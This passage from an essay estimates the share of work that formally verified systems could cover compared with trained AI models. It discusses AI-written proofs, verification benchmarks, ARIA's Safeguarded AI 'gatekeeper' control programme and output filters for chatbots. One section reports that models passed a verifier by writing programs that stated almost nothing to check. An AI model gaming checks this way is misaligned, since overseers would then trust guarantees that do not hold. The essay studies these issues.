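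There seems to be no credible estimate of how much software or hardware has a full formal specification. Any estimate would depend on how much the specification has to cover. Compilers for many programming languages check that a program never adds a number to a name, so much software has a proof of one narrow property. Full specifications are far rarer. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C when researchers completed its main proof in 2009. The Linux kernel, which has no such proof, has more than 30 million lines.

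Existing proofs therefore cover a very small share of work, measured by wages. Suppose software and computing account for 6% of US wages. Even if a tenth of that work had full specifications and proofs, surely a large overestimate, that would be 0.6% of all wages.

### A range for the whole economy

Counting only existing proofs would understate the potential of verified systems, because much work that nobody has formally specified could be specified. The low and high columns in the table below are guesses at how much of each kind of work could be formally specified in full with today's science and a lot of effort. The wage shares are rounded approximations for the United States.

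| Kind of work | Share of wages | Low | High | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computing | 6% | 10% | 50% | 0.6–3.0 |
| Engineering | 3% | 10% | 40% | 0.3–1.2 |
| Business and finance | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.5–2.0 |
| Office and administrative work | 9% | 10% | 40% | 0.9–3.6 |
| Production and transport | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0.5–3.0 |
| Everything else | 62% | 0% | 5% | 0–3.1 |
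| Total | 100% | | | 2.8–15.9 |

The high figure for computing is based on the assumption that half of a programmer's work produces something exact, such as a file in the right format, and the other half is finding out what people want and making the software pleasant to use. In office work, payroll and scheduling can be defined exactly, but most phone calls and letters can't. Production looks promising because manufacturers already set tolerances, but a proof about a robot arm also needs an accurate model of the arm and whatever it picks up.

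The last row, which includes management, medicine, teaching, sales, care and building work, matters most. A few parts of these jobs have exact conditions, such as a maximum dose or a timetable without clashes, but these usually specify only part of a larger task. Even with the high guesses for every other row, a quarter of the work in this row would need full specifications for the total to reach about 28%, close to the railway's 30%. That seems very unlikely unless the work is reorganised, as when a form replaces a letter.

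Verified systems could cover 3% to 16% of paid work, but trained networks can't cover all of the remaining 84% to 97%, which includes physical tasks such as laying bricks and lifting patients. If trained networks can attempt half of all paid work, including everything that has a specification, their coverage is between 3 and 18 times that of verified systems. Even a threefold difference is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that developers will switch to verified systems.

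### What wages leave out

Some of the work in this estimate is worth far more than its wages, such as a ten-minute safety check that prevents a derailment. The few engineers who designed the Pentium's divider cannot have earned anything close to the $475 million that its flaw cost Intel. If specified work is worth five times its wages because of the disasters it prevents, and all other work is worth exactly its wages, specified work's share rises from 3%–16% to 13%–49%.

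This correction is the most favourable one for verified systems, and it is probably too large. Most of the specified work in the table is payroll, scheduling and ordinary software, where mistakes do little harm. Much of the work where mistakes do the most harm has no formal specification, including surgery, diagnosis and deciding whether to evacuate a town. If these jobs are also worth several times their wages, most of the correction disappears.

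Wages also don't measure the value of products that nobody sells yet. O\*NET lists the jobs people have now, and hardly anyone is employed to give adults five-minute tutoring sessions late at night. Yet teaching and tutoring account for 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to Forklightning. New products could also include more verified systems. Few companies pay for fully proved software at today's prices, but many more might if AI made proofs cheap.

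Chatbots are often free, so wages and GDP leave out much of their value. Economists try to measure it as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains how to estimate this by asking people how much money they would accept to give the product up. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20 for it, that person should accept $30, because giving it up also saves the subscription.

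Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes surveys that put this question to 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026. The estimated US surplus from generative AI rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year. The second figure comes from about 115 million adult users and an average of $125 a month:

115 million × $125 × 12 ≈ $172 billion

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimated the surplus at $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google reported about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year. By that estimate, valuing chatbots by their sales would have missed more than nine tenths of the benefit.

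Users' valuations are very uneven. The median user would accept just $11.40 a month to give up the tools, so a minority who gave high figures account for most of the total. If everyone valued the tools at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion. People who have never had to give up a tool may also misjudge how they would cope without it.

The surplus covers all uses of generative AI, including code, so only part of it comes from open-ended work. That part is probably large, since Stanford HAI lists practical guidance and information-seeking, along with technical help, among the uses associated with a higher surplus.

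Even so, $172 billion is small compared with the roughly $11 trillion that Americans earn in wages. Adding all of it to the value of work without a specification would lower the top of the range only from 16% to 15.8%. Unpaid work at home is a much larger omission. Raising children and caring for elderly parents have no formal specification, and if such work were worth a quarter as much as all paid work, the top of the range would fall to about 13%.

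## Trained models that produce verified work

Trained networks now write proofs, and engineers can put a trained network inside a system whose overall behaviour they have specified. A bank might have a language model write its account-closing program, along with a proof that the program never closes the wrong account, and then run the program without the model. The estimate of 3% to 16% and all four scoring conventions compare verified systems with trained networks as if they were separate, so the size of the gap depends on which of the two categories the program is counted under.

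### Programs that come with proofs

When a model writes a program and a proof, a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses for language models. A model that makes things up does little harm here, because the checker rejects the bad proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code.

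The resulting guarantee depends on the checker, the specification and a mathematical description of the computer that runs the program, not on the language model.

Proofs used to take a lot of work. The proof of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of the program.

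Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

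The project began with fuzz tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a set size:

For every input x under 64 MB, program(x) exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

No test could try every such input, because their number has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these tests, and the Rocq proof checker accepted them. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in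 a widely used library for reading XML files.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that a program loads while it runs. Most servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports what he believes is the first published proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux.

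A guarantee against crashes is also only a partial specification. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy it, unless the original test included an assertion about the picture. The proof of seL4 covers what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes, so comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates how much less work proofs now take.

In a closer comparison from February 2026, the company Theorem's AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program proof from one proof language to another, with proofs. This took about two person-days, and the company estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI. The statements were already formal, so nobody had to work out what to prove.

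Anthropic's project also included some fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how Python behaves. That account could have been wrong, so the interpreter still had to be compared with the standard version of Python. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases.

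### Benchmarks for verified code

Models do much worse when they have to start from a problem written in English. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 687 programming problems from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust programs.

| System | Success rate from problem to verified program |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt per problem | 1.88% |
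| GPT-5.5 | 5.51% |
| VCG, a team of agents built on Opus 4.7 | 7.79% |

VCG is Vempaty and colleagues' own system. It can repair a proof after the verifier rejects it, so part of its lead over plain Opus 4.7 comes from doing more work on each problem. Newer models have replaced both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and would probably score higher.

These rates are consistent with the proofs for 123 libraries because the tasks differ. In Anthropic's project, the conditions came from the old fuzz tests, and Claude had weeks to find proofs. On VeriContest, the model also has to decide what conditions the program should satisfy.

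A model can get a very high verification rate by writing programs that state very little for the verifier to check. Vempaty and colleagues had Opus 4.7 follow an earlier method for writing verified programs, with ten attempts at each of 164 short problems. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But only about 86 of them stated any condition on the program's answer, and only about 31 connected that condition to a separately written specification. For programs that stated no such condition, the verifier checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that their answers were right.

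Even a stated condition may be too weak. For example, an empty list passes a check that only tests whether a list is in order. VCG requires every proof to refer to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck because proofs now take less effort. They agree that models are very good at finding bugs this way, but a run by a model alone doesn't yet show that the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of saying "formally verified software".

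Programs with proofs would still extend what verified systems do, because faster proving lets those systems take on more of the 3% to 16% of work that people could formally specify. It doesn't raise the upper end of that range, because it doesn't help with work that has no specification, such as writing a letter.

### Specifying the car instead of the camera

A second combination puts the trained network inside a larger system. A car with automatic emergency braking may use a trained network to spot pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can write a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, since people come in wheelchairs, in costumes and half hidden behind vans. But engineers can specify what the whole car must do:

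Whenever the car is moving, its distance to every person and object is at least d.

This is a condition on positions, which a machine can check. Engineers can then work backwards to what the network has to achieve. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes with deceleration a, it needs this much room to stop at distance d from something standing still:

room needed = v × t + v² / (2a) + d

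At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres, the car needs 3 + 15 + 2 = 20 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 68 metres. At the lower speed, the network therefore has to report an obstacle in the car's path before the car is within 20 metres of it. Missing a pedestrian at 50 metres does no harm, and neither does mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, provided the car brakes in time.

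This gives the network an exact task without defining a pedestrian, but someone still has to show that the network performs it. Even a modest camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and nobody can list all the images that show an obstacle 20 metres away. Engineers can measure how often the network misses an obstacle and use that rate as an assumption. If the camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a separate radar misses one in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million, provided their failures are independent. They would not be independent if snow covered both sensors.

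The proof also needs a model of the street. If the model allows pedestrians to move anywhere, no moving car can be proved safe, because someone could step out too late for it to stop. If the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the proof doesn't apply to real streets, where they sometimes step out. Engineers therefore have to estimate how likely people are to step out, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates.

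A parked car satisfies the safety condition, just as a silent chatbot never gives harmful advice. For a car, however, the other requirements are fairly easy to add. For example, it must reach the address within 40 minutes and must not brake harder than a set limit except in an emergency. These conditions cover most of what a passenger wants.

This combination can let verified systems do new work, such as driving through a city, which a hand-written program can't do without trained vision. In the wage estimate, the share of production and transport work that could be fully specified ranged from 5% to 30%. An increase from 5% to 30% would add 2.5 percentage points to the coverage of verified systems.

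### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build systems like these. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after it had been proved safe enough.

Trained models would carry out most of the steps. Some would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and define what counts as safe and successful. Others would search for proofs, which a simple, trustworthy checker would examine. Training would also turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify, which would run the grid. If the gatekeeper couldn't verify one of the network's plans, a more cautious backup system would take over.

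Dalrymple expected such systems to produce less value than AI without restrictions. He argued that countries might still agree to use them if they could end the most dangerous period within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. In his diagram, people at the time expected a share of 3%, but the true figure after a successful programme would be 20%. These shares are assumptions in a simple model of how countries might cooperate. They imply a capability gap of about 33 times at 3%, 20 times at 5% and 5 times at 20%. The wage estimate, which gave trained networks between 3 and 18 times the coverage of verified systems, falls mostly within the same range.

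ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning part of its programme. It cancelled that part because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, making those tools more powerful would achieve more than training specialised models to use them.

That was probably sensible, given how well general-purpose models now write proofs. But it means the programme won't test the competitiveness objection as planned. Dalrymple wanted the cancelled work to produce a trained controller, in simulation, that had provable safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them.

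ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. In the updated thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann cites as a precedent an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

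As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains, industrial processes, research planning and medical devices. Another aim is to make scientific models, such as those for climate and epidemics, easier to check. A longer list of possible applications includes patient triage and robots that operate around people, but not conversation, advice or creative writing.

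Ammann acknowledges that as AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore developing ways for people to question specifications, for example by showing them odd cases that a rule allows. It is also studying how the people affected by a system could agree on what counts as an acceptable risk. A proof checker can't decide what risk is acceptable for a power grid or what "harmful advice" means for a chatbot.

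### One certified property of a conversation

In the third combination, a trained network writes the replies and engineers guarantee one property of them. Recognising every way of asking "Are you a robot?" is hard because the property depends on what the user means. A property of the reply's text can be much easier to guarantee. The bank could put a small program between the network and the customer:

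output(r) = r if r passes the check, and a fixed apology otherwise

If the apology passes the check, so does every other output. The proof is a couple of lines long and would hold for any network, including one that wrote random letters.

Suppose a bank checks a model's replies to customers and rejects any that contain another customer's account number in digits. The bank can guarantee that no such reply gets out, but a reply that spells the number out in words would pass. The bank could extend the check to number words, but somebody would then have to think of other languages and codes. The guarantee covers only the check's definition of privacy, which may be narrower than what the bank's customers mean by the word.

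The check also leaves the quality of the letter to the network, so the dreadful reply to Ms Okafor would pass.

With this combination, a system that has a proof can attempt every conversation the network can, by the definition of coverage. But the combination doesn't give any letter a full formal specification. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can state exactly what the engine has to do but have no formula for a good seat. He thinks there can't be a uniform notion of correctness for the parts of software closest to users. Proving a property of a chatbot is like proving that the seat won't catch fire, which doesn't show that the seat is good.

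### Who gets the credit

No author seems to have argued explicitly about which side should get credit for joint work. Dalrymple came closest. He wanted opaque models to search for the proofs, and he compared the value of the results with that of unrestricted AI, which implicitly counts the joint work on the verified side.

The railway example shows how each answer affects the gap. The trained network scored 73.5 points and the verified system scored 25.5. Suppose a language model now writes a program that tells passengers when their train leaves, with a proof that its answers match the timetable. Questions about departure times are worth 15 of the 40 points for customer conversation. The program handles 95% of them and scores 14.25 points, while the network handled 70% and scored 10.5.

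| Who gets credit for the program | Trained network | Verified system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verified side | 73.5 | 39.75 | 1.85 |
| The trained side | 77.25 | 25.5 | 3.03 |
| Neither | 73.5 | 25.5 | 2.88 |
| Both | 77.25 | 39.75 | 1.94 |

The case for crediting the verified side is that the program runs without the language model. If the railway deleted the model, the program would give passengers the same answers and the proof would still be valid. Kleppmann's point about proof checkers supports this view, because a checker treats a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

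The argument for crediting trained models with verified work is that few people would pay for the proofs without them. A new version of a library also compiles to different machine code, which needs a new proof, so a company that gave up trained models would have to pay experts to update its proofs or keep using old software.

Either rule gives odd results if people apply it everywhere. If the trained side gets credit for everything a model helped to prove, and models eventually write all the proofs, the verified side's score will fall to zero and the gap will become infinite, even though the world will have more verified software than ever. If the verified side gets credit for anything that comes with a proof, the account-number check could almost eliminate the gap. If the railway put a similar check on its network's conversations and reports, and the check never blocked a good one, the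 verified side would gain their full value of 46 and reach 71.5, for a ratio of 1.03, although nobody had proved that any reply was good.

Giving credit to neither side shows what each could do without the other. That may be interesting as history, but it is relevant to fewer real choices as models write more of the proofs.

The best rule depends on what a developer is being asked to give up. If the developer is asked to stop running trained networks on the railway, the program belongs on both sides of the ratio, because a railway that keeps its network can use the program too, and the ratio is 1.94. If the developer is asked to stop building powerful models at all, the railway loses both the network and its source of cheap proofs, and 3.03 is more accurate. That may be somewhat too high, because an engineer could prove a simple timetable program correct by hand. For a library that needs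 600,000 lines of proof, paying people to write them would be much less realistic.

For the chatbot with an account-number check, an evaluator should credit the verified check for keeping the numbers private and the network for the writing. The evaluator could list the two separately, since combining them requires deciding how to weigh privacy against a good letter.

### Whether any combination reaches conversation

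The car's specification works because recognising a pedestrian is one step towards a result that engineers can define. Some conversations also lead to such a result. When Ms Okafor writes to the bank about her late father's account, a trained network can read her letter and fill in a form. A verified program can check the form against the bank's records, ask her to confirm it, close the account only once and send the balance to the right person. If the network misreads the letter, she can correct the form before anything happens. The bank can specify and prove that the program does nothing without her confirmation, even though nobody can specify what it means to understand a letter.

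The same approach works for booking a ticket, changing an address or ordering a spare part. In the railway example, it might cover more of the 40 points for conversation than the 15 for train times. How much more would depend on how many passengers want something done rather than advice or a sympathetic reply to a complaint.

When the conversation matters for its own sake, as when someone needs sympathy, the larger result is as hard to define as the reply. Tutoring has an exact measure in the pupil's exam mark, but proving that a lesson will raise it would require an accurate mathematical model of the pupil. The mark is also only a proxy for what the pupil understands.

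The three combinations can therefore guarantee only the transaction that a conversation leads to, or one property of its text. People still have to judge whether the rest of the conversation is good.
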